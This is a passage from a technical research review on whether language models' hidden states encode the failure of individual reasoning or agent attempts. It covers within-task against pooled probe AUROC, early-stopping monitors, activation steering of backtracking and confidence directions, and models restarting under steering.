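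The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but within either task it is exactly 0.50. The predictor would help someone choose which task to attempt, but it can't identify which attempt is failing.

Any pooled AUROC, meaning one calculated over runs from many tasks, splits in the same way:

pooled AUROC = λ · (within-task AUROC) + (1 − λ) · (cross-task AUROC)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. It is 0.18 in the example but shrinks quickly as tasks are added. In one collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, λ was 0.00068. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would raise the pooled score there by 0.00034, so the pooled score barely measures whether a predictor can distinguish attempts at the same task.

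### The same problem attempted 256 times

Bulut (2026) applied the within-problem test to mathematical reasoning in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. He used public data containing 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. He ran the model over the stored solutions to recover its hidden states, then trained a probe on the states at the first four tokens of the reasoning. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the 0.84 Joey David reported for a similar probe in 2025.

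Only 22 of the problems had enough successes and failures to compare the two within each problem. On these, the same probe scored 0.496, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.466 to 0.527. It remained indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The pooled score fell to about 0.55 by token 32 and stayed near that level. Bulut infers that the early hidden states carry information about the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes.

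Problem difficulty alone can produce scores as high as those in the probing literature. Bulut rated each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the solution, although 92 per cent of problems had only one other attempt.

A probe trained on pooled data might overlook a weak signal about the attempt because difficulty predicts the outcome so much better. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. When he fitted a separate probe to each problem, three of the 22 had a strong signal from the start, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of them, the failed solutions were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones because the model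 had answered without reasoning. A probe can therefore detect some failures almost immediately, but only a small share of them.

These results come from one fairly small model, and Bulut recovered its hidden states with a compressed version whose next-token predictions matched the stored text about 91 per cent of the time. He also tested two other small models on new problems, where adding measurements from the first 512 tokens to a prediction based on the question raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which includes zero but leaves a moderate effect possible.

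### What a perfect error detector would score

A probe is expected to score near chance after four tokens, because most attempts haven't gone wrong by then. In the primes problem, every rollout that has correctly reached 28 is equally likely to fail if the earlier text makes no difference. Whether it fails depends on later sampling, so no probe could predict the error.

A probe that detects an error perfectly can still have a modest AUROC for the final outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts that reach 28, 900 write 41, of which 680 succeed and 220 fail because of later mistakes. The other 100 write 31, of which 20 recover and 80 fail. Pairing each of the 300 failures with each of the 700 successes gives 210,000 pairs. A probe that flags every 31 and nothing else ranks the failure higher in 80 × 680 = 54,400 pairs and ties in 80 × 20 + 220 × 680 = 151,200. Ties count as half, so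 the AUROC is (54,400 + 75,600) / 210,000 = 0.62.

Low within-problem scores early in a response therefore show that a model's hidden states contain little advance information about the outcome. The model may still detect errors it has already made. Testing this requires a label for what has happened so far, such as whether the latest answer is wrong or whether the last step lowered the chance of success.

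Zhang and colleagues' labels are of this kind, and one reasoning trace can contain both right and wrong answers. Their results could therefore hold up better in a within-problem comparison than predictions from the first few tokens did. Bulut expects such a comparison, and a baseline that uses only the question, to shrink their scores substantially. He also cites an earlier within-problem analysis of complete traces by Yuan and colleagues, in which some differences were as small as 0.13 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a difference of that size would give an AUROC of about 0.54.

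### Probes for value and for changes in value

The probe in POISE, the reinforcement learning method by Choi and colleagues, is trained to predict the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt, so by design it estimates the prompt's difficulty. It uses hidden states from the last few tokens of both the prompt and the reasoning.

If five of eight rollouts are correct, the target is 4/7 (0.57) for each correct rollout and 5/7 (0.71) for each wrong one. Within this group, a probe that correctly rated the wrong rollouts lower would do worse. But over many groups with the same success rate, the target is unrelated to the rollout's own result. The reasoning tokens may still help the probe, since a rollout that is going well is evidence that the problem is easy. The probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of this evidence it uses.

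Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the same kind of information in individual neurons, their term for single numbers in the hidden state. They trained a small network to predict value at each token, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. Its predictions stayed about as good when fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs remained. They call these remaining inputs value neurons.

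Their main tests used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so these neurons can't contain information about the attempt itself. Across four models and two benchmarks, the neurons' average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length did better than the neurons on both benchmarks. At the end of the response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but that score again combines problems of different difficulty.

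The second part of the study measures something closer to noticing a failure. Xu and colleagues divided responses into paragraphs, estimated the value at each boundary by sampling continuations, and trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph changed that value. For the paragraph containing 31 in the primes example, the change is −0.5. They call the probe's most useful inputs "dopamine neurons", after the neurons in animals that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In one example, a neuron's activation drops sharply where the model makes a logical mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve.

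The team trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, which makes difficulty a confound again. A change that passes this filter must be a fall if the value started at 0.9, because the value can't go above 1, and must be a rise if it started at 0.1. A probe could therefore predict the direction of many of these changes just by estimating the value before the paragraph. The filter also excludes the ordinary steps that a model would have to tell apart from errors.

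A separate experiment avoids the first problem by comparing continuations of the same text, so the difficulty of the question couldn't determine the choice. At each paragraph break, the model generated four candidate continuations, and the probe chose the one with the highest predicted change in value. Average accuracy on MATH-500 for three models was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 when the choice was random and 67.3 when it was based on the model's estimate of each candidate's chance of being correct. The gains over random choice ranged from 2.3 to 8.3 points. This is some of the better evidence that hidden states carry information about how well a particular attempt is going, though the experiment doesn't measure how often the probe detects an error.

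### Agents that seem doomed from the start

If researchers can predict that a tool-using agent will fail, they can save a lot of compute by abandoning the run early. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on a crafting game and a simulated online shop, with 800 runs of each model on each task. After each round of interaction, a linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run would fail.

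They compared the hidden-state probe with a predictor based on visible behaviour, such as error messages and the probability of the agent's tokens. In the first round, the behavioural predictor was barely better than chance, and it became informative only around the third or fourth. The probe's AUROC in the first round already matched or exceeded the behavioural predictor's later peak, and it peaked in the second round. One exception was the Llama model in the shop, where the probe became informative only after two rounds.

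Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop runs at any of the first six rounds. They set the thresholds so that about 90 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded could finish. This cut the number of generated tokens by 24.7 to 60.2 per cent, depending on the model and environment.

Ruan and colleagues kept each task's runs together when splitting the data, so the probes couldn't memorise tasks. But a rule based only on task difficulty can also produce large savings. In the example with two programming tasks, stopping every attempt at the second task would abandon half of all runs and lose one success out of ten, which exactly meets the 90 per cent target. The rule would do this without distinguishing between attempts at the same task. Ruan and colleagues sampled each task four or eight times, so their data could be used to test whether the probes make that distinction.

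Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, measured how the hidden state moves from turn to turn. Their curvature measure is the cosine of the angle between successive movements, which is 1 if the state keeps moving in the same direction and −1 if it reverses. Across six combinations of model and task type, the average cosine was 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed runs. Failed runs were also longer, so the team compared states at matching turn numbers. This controls for length but not for the difficulty of individual tasks, and harder tasks may produce more reversals even in successful runs.

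### Within-task scores for agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether early signals remain when the task and model are held constant. The table shows predictions from the behaviour of three Llama 3 models on programming tasks. The last row uses only each model's failure rate on each task.

| Turns observed | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
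| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None, failure rate only | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The within-task score rises as the run continues. Among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, it rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the rise isn't only due to short runs dropping out of the data. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two to twenty turns. In a third collection, with 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for stronger models. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This may be because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, but the models also differed in other ways.

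Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested whether hidden states contain information that visible behaviour lacks. They used ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and trained linear probes on four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one Qwen configuration, at 0.551, differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests.

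The probes worked. They recovered the code repository almost perfectly from the same hidden states, and they reached an AUROC of 1 when given a test feature that contained the outcome. The Laguna data could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a smaller effect. The team excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, and trained the probes on pooled outcomes. A probe trained to separate attempts at the same task might find somewhat more signal, as Bulut's did.

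Published monitoring systems had the same weakness. Automata scored 0.507 within tasks after one turn, and EarlyEval scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step. The critique also found a flaw in tests that cut runs after a fixed percentage of their length. A run's length at the 25 per cent mark reveals its final length, which a monitor can't know yet. This flaw raised Automata's score from 0.566 to 0.630. Zhang and colleagues' predictions made before the answer may have a similar advantage, because they also measured positions as percentages of each piece's final length.

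By the end of a run, success and failure can be easy to tell apart. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) generated 50 runs per task with three models on three agent benchmarks and represented each action and tool response with a separate text-embedding model. Predictors fitted to about 33 labelled runs of a task separated successes from failures among the remaining runs with AUROCs of up to 0.95. A version designed for unfinished runs stopped 45 per cent of them on one benchmark, and 84 per cent of its predictions for the stopped runs were correct. On another benchmark it stopped 37 per cent, with 90 per cent correct. On the third, its predictions were near chance.

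These scores are compatible with the critique's results for early turns. The highest scores come from complete runs, and the predictors had examples of success and failure on the same task, which an agent attempting it for the first time wouldn't have. Gill and colleagues also used only the visible actions and responses, not the agent's hidden states. Their results show that the text of a run can contain strong evidence of its outcome, but not that the model writing it represents that evidence internally.

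### How accurate a monitor must be

To estimate when stopping early helps, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and counted the tasks solved. With 2 million tokens, the Qwen model solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by estimated difficulty and token use, compared with 53 when it attempted them in order. In a similar test with Laguna, adding Automata to stop unpromising runs after five turns gave no further improvement.

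They then simulated monitors of different accuracy. With a budget of 10 million tokens, stopping runs after five turns let Laguna solve more tasks only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With 5 million tokens, the threshold was about 0.93. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. For Qwen3-Coder, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million.

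These thresholds apply to abandoning a run. A much weaker signal can help a model decide when to write "wait" and recheck its work, because a false alarm then does less harm. Suppose a signal flags 60 per cent of failing attempts and 40 per cent of sound ones, giving an AUROC of 0.60. Abandoning every flagged attempt would throw away 40 per cent of the successes. Rechecking them would use extra tokens and spoil a few correct answers, but it could rescue some of the failures.

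### Before and after reinforcement learning

None of these studies compares how well a model's hidden states separate its failing attempts from its successful ones before and after RL. Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing kinds of training. Their probe worked much better on the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model than on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the encoding of correctness. But the distilled model was trained to imitate R1's text and had no RL of its own. The two models also wrote very different responses, and a long trace in which the model has already checked its answer gives a probe more information to use.

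Xu and colleagues compared two models trained with RLVR from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The models' value neurons overlapped more than they would by chance. This fits the idea that the neurons existed before RL, but both models could also have developed them in training. In POISE, the probe kept predicting value accurately while RL changed the policy. But the probe was updated along with the policy and predicts the value of the prompt, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the policy became better at representing its own errors.

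A direct test of whether RL makes errors easier to detect from hidden states would have to keep the text constant, because RL also changes which mistakes a model makes. Researchers could take one set of rollouts with labelled errors, run the checkpoints from before and after RL on it, and train a separate probe on each checkpoint's hidden states. If the probe on the later checkpoint separated wrong steps from right ones better within the same problems, RL would have made the errors easier to detect. Olmo 3's public checkpoints would make this test possible, including for the version that went straight from pretraining to RL.

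## Whether the internal signal causes the correction

Information in a model's hidden states about a failing attempt can help the model recover only if later computation uses that information. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and observing what the model writes.

### Reading a signal and using it

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, which are both 1 after "28 + 13 = 31" and both 0 after "28 + 13 = 41". A probe could detect the error perfectly from either one. Suppose also that the logit of "wait" includes the term 3b and doesn't depend on a. If an experimenter changes b from 1 to 0 after the error, the odds of "wait" fall by a factor of e³, or about 20, while changing a has no effect. Because a and b are always equal in ordinary text, the experimenter couldn't learn from recordings of hidden states alone which one affects the odds of "wait".

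In real models, experimenters add a vector v to the hidden state as the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

This is called activation steering, and α sets its strength. Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. The vector may be a probe's weights or a difference between average hidden states, like the one Tsui used for the speaker's role.

If adding a direction to the model's activations produces more corrections, the model can respond to that direction, but a direction that made it write "wait" everywhere would also produce more corrections. Removing the direction is more informative. For example, if a model writes "wait" after 60 per cent of wrong lines and 10 per cent of right ones, removing an error signal should lower the rate after wrong lines towards 10 per cent and leave the rate after right lines almost unchanged. Removing a general tendency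 to recheck might halve both rates, to 30 and 5 per cent.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a probe on the last layer to end reasoning early. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that by that layer a model has finished the main computation that ranks possible next tokens. A signal that appears only there can't affect that ranking.

### Steering with an error probe

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a complete solution was wrong. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B. They then tried to use it to raise the accuracy of this model and its 7-billion-parameter version. Neither is a reasoning model.

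Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Subtracting the probe's direction during generation changed the 3B model's accuracy from 53 per cent to between 47 and 56 per cent, depending on how strongly it was subtracted. The 7B model gained at most 4 points. When the 3B model wrote 12 solutions per problem, choosing the one with the lowest predicted chance of error gave 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for a majority vote. Asking the models to revise only the answers known to be wrong raised accuracy by 1 point.

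The steering experiment doesn't test whether the signal triggers corrections. If the signal did trigger them, subtracting it should make corrections less likely, and accuracy could fall. Yuan and colleagues expected subtraction to improve reasoning, which would happen only if the signal caused the errors. They also measured accuracy, not how often the models rechecked their work.

Their remaining test replaced the model's hidden states with those from a correct solution, or blended the two. An equal blend cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65 per cent to zero. But hidden states from another solution also encode different words, so this drop is weak evidence about the error signal. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. That gain doesn't fit the paper's conclusion, although it probably comes from only a few attempts.

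In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe recognised reasoning that carried an error forward, but steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along a random one. The error rate stayed near 0 per cent for two types of example and near 94 per cent for a third, regardless of steering. Pooled results had at first seemed to show the error rate rising from 5.3 to 30.3 per cent because they averaged the three types together.

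Steering along a probe's direction can also fail because the probe's weights don't match how an error changes the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has two components, a and b, where a is the error signal plus noise and b is the same noise alone. The best probe calculates a − b, so its weights are (1, −1), but a real error changes the hidden state by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) also changes b, which a real error doesn't do, so later layers may respond differently than they would to an error.

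### Agents that rank actions correctly and choose wrongly

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Represented but Not Used* that this difference matters in agents. They tested two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 map and sees only the neighbouring cells, but its prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits an instruction.

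Before the agent wrote anything, a linear probe used its hidden states to rank the available actions. In Grid, the correct ranking came from the shortest path to the goal on the known map. In WebShop, it came from the average reward of 40 sampled continuations after clicking on each product. The table gives the percentage of decisions in each category.

| Environment | Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the agent right | Both wrong |
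|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

In at least a third of decisions, the agent chose a worse action even though the probe identified the better one. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation.

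These figures may overstate what the agents had computed. The researchers trained the value probe on the correct rankings, and another probe could recover the known Grid map almost perfectly. The value probe might therefore combine the positions of the goal and nearby obstacles into a ranking that the model never computed. However, the value probe also did well where an obstacle forced a detour and moving straight towards the goal would have been wrong.

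Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the agents' choices. The team then measured how hidden states change when the values of actions change, for example by comparing two Grid prompts that differ only in whether one cell is blocked. Adding such changes to the hidden states, a method they call Natural Value Transport, shifted choices towards the better action more reliably, mainly in later layers. Random changes of the same size didn't do this consistently. Finding no effect from steering along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use the information.

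On complete tasks, the researchers used the probe to choose an action and Natural Value Transport to push the agent towards it. Success on 100 Grid maps rose from 14 to 30 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, from 58 to 64 per cent for GPT-OSS, and from 59 to 68 per cent for the larger Qwen model. Average WebShop rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by between 0.03 and 0.09. Some of the gain in Grid may have come from a separate rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-rated valid move.

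These agents improved because an external program read their hidden states and changed them. Without it, they often chose badly even when the better option could be read from those states. A model could similarly fail to correct a mistake that is detectable in its hidden states, though this study examined choices between future actions, not errors already made.

### Directions that make a model backtrack

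Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, started from a model's corrections and looked for the activations that precede them. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is the base model Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate R1's text.

The researchers collected the distilled model's responses to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then ran the *base* model over the same text and averaged its layer-10 activations at the positions about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They subtracted the overall average to get a steering vector.

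Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The base model never backtracked, whether the added vector came from its own activations or the distilled model's. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so the models seem to share a representation that only the distilled model uses to start backtracking. The vector doesn't directly raise the logit of "wait", so its effect must depend on later computation.

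It isn't clear what the direction represents. It is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several inputs to the behaviour. They didn't test whether it is more active after wrong steps than right ones. Adding random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, although less than adding the direction did, so some of the behaviour may be a response to any disturbance.

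In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined the same distilled model just before it wrote "wait". They trained a crosscoder, a network that breaks down the activations of the base and distilled models into 32,768 features, with only a few active at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if the feature were set to zero. They then steered the model with the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

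The researchers steered the features on a response to a request for three primes that add up to 100. Different features made the model return to its initial approach, recall irrelevant facts, express uncertainty or finish. Some of the features that promoted "wait" only produced strings of "WaitWait". The activations before "wait" can therefore affect what the model does next. But in this example the model had already found a correct answer (2, 19 and 79) when it wrote "wait", so the researchers were steering how it rechecked a correct answer rather than how it fixed an error.

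The team also steered four features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems, 81 of which the model had originally solved. The median response became 21 to 45 per cent longer, but more reconsideration did not reliably produce more correct answers. The model solved 79, 81 and 84 problems with three of the features, and 61 with the fourth.

### Confidence and the decision to recheck

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested two models trained with RL, Olmo 3 32B Think and Qwen3-32B, and one trained by imitation, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In 84 to 89 per cent of responses, the models proposed only one distinct answer but stated it about five to nine times before stopping.

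After these statements, the researchers inserted "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probability of each digit. They subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction. For Olmo 3, subtracting this direction just after a proposed answer raised the probability of a word such as "wait" by 36 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 points.

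The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as a direction fitted to the difference between answers that the model reconsidered and those it kept. The second direction had less effect on stated confidence. For Olmo 3, switching between positive and negative steering changed stated confidence by 4.7 points with the confidence direction, but by only 1.1 with the second direction. This suggests that the decision to recheck depends partly on something like confidence, and that the confidence direction does more than make the model write "wait".

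Steering towards confidence for the rest of a response removed an average of about four further answer statements and 1,300 tokens. Steering away from it added about five statements and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little either way, so most of the rechecks that steering added or removed probably didn't affect the answer.

A model could also become less confident because a problem is hard, whether or not its current attempt has gone wrong, so low confidence doesn't show that it has detected a mistake. Without steering, stated confidence was only weakly related to whether the model stopped, with a rank correlation of 0.22 within responses. That correlation could have reached at most 0.57, because the models rechecked far more answers than they settled on.

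### A checking mechanism in a model trained by RL

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the number puzzle Countdown directly with RL, following the R1-Zero recipe. The trained model tries one combination of numbers after another and labels each "(this works)" or, if the target is 28, "(not 28)". This allowed the researchers to examine its activations just before each label.

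They looked for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens. When the model had found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10 per cent of their attention to the target number in the prompt. They switched off these heads on 300 problems that the model had originally solved and verified. The model then almost always labelled the correct solution as wrong and kept searching. Switching off just three of the heads had nearly the same effect.

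These heads normally activate later parts of the network that promote words such as "success". Switching off those later parts made the model less certain, but it usually still gave the right verdict, so they can't be the whole mechanism. Steering with a probe for the verdict had the opposite effect to switching off the heads. In one example, the model calculated 52 when the target was 46 and wrote "Yes, we got it!"

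Here an internal signal about correctness clearly controls what the model does next. But the heads seem to signal a match more than an error, since without them the model treats every attempt as a failure. The model also checks every attempt, so it doesn't have to decide when to check. And the Countdown prompt includes the target, whereas a model that has written 28 + 13 = 31 must work out the correct sum itself.

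The base model could perform the same checks when given five examples. Switching off the heads that attended to the target disrupted its checks too, but switching off the three heads identified in the trained model had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that RL strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. After similar interventions, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned by imitation, often gave a wrong verdict and then corrected it with text such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." That model apparently had another way to check its answer.

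### Restarts under activation steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models recover when steering pushes their responses off course. They gave five models 38 simple requests, such as explaining how to calculate a probability, and added the direction of an unrelated feature to the activations at every token. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that a judge model gave first attempts an average score of about 30 out of 100.

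In one response, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses. In about half of these, or 3.8 per cent of all steered responses, the last attempt scored higher than the first. The rate was below 1 per cent for the four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 unsteered trials, where the answers were generally good, so they weren't restarting indiscriminately. Most tests that plant errors in text lack this control.

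The team looked for a cause by comparing responses paired with their own prompts to responses paired with other prompts, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting these features to zero during steered responses lowered the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. When the team instead removed random features with similar activity, the rate of successful recovery was 4.2 per cent. Each of the main conditions had nearly 5,000 responses, so the fall to 2.8 per cent is unlikely to be chance, but almost three-quarters of the recoveries remained.

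The 26 features don't simply detect off-topic text. Eight were more active in on-topic text, and removing only those eight reduced restarts on 20 new prompts about as much as removing the other 18. Removing all 26 lowered the rate of successful recovery on the new prompts from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a difference of only three responses with about 240 per condition.

Another control tested the off-topic text without the steering that produced it. The researchers began the model's answer with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered response, then let it continue unsteered. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. With steering still on, it restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of responses to the same prompts, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart,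 and the model needn't detect interference with its activations.

McKenzie and colleagues think that staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under steering, text after a natural correction scored 54.5 on a separate scale. Continuations scored 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length and 8.7 with no opening, so the on-topic opening accounts for about half of the improvement. Selection could account for some of the remaining difference, because the team began with episodes in which the model had recovered but didn't select the new continuations for success.

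The tendency to restart is easy to increase. Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself drifting. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic responses that went off topic, acknowledged it and then answered properly. They trained only on the text from the acknowledgement onwards, so the model wouldn't learn to go off topic.

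As the share of these examples rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the model restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. This result comes from a single training recipe on a small model, which was trained without steering. Applying steering during training might have taught the model to resist it.

### An error detector, a habit or both

A restart triggered by visible text can still involve an error detector. Unless an experimenter interferes, a model's hidden states depend only on the text, so it would have to detect a mistake by reading that text. A detector differs from a habit in that its response depends on the text being wrong. Llama-3.3-70B's restarts partly meet this condition because they followed off-topic text and never occurred in ordinary answers. The features the team removed appear to contribute, but they explain only a minority of the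 recoveries.

The Countdown model gives the clearest evidence of both a checking habit and an internal signal. It checks every attempt, and an internal comparison with the target determines whether it marks the attempt as correct. In the distilled and larger reasoning models, researchers have found activations that control rechecking, but they haven't shown that these activations distinguish wrong steps from right ones. A general signal for low confidence would explain many of the results, including why the models repeatedly check correct answers.

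The evidence that RL creates such mechanisms is even weaker. Ward's and Troitskii's teams studied a model trained by imitation, and Cheng and colleagues didn't compare their RL-trained models with earlier checkpoints. Only Lee and colleagues compared a model before and after outcome-based RL, and they found much of the checking mechanism already in the base model.
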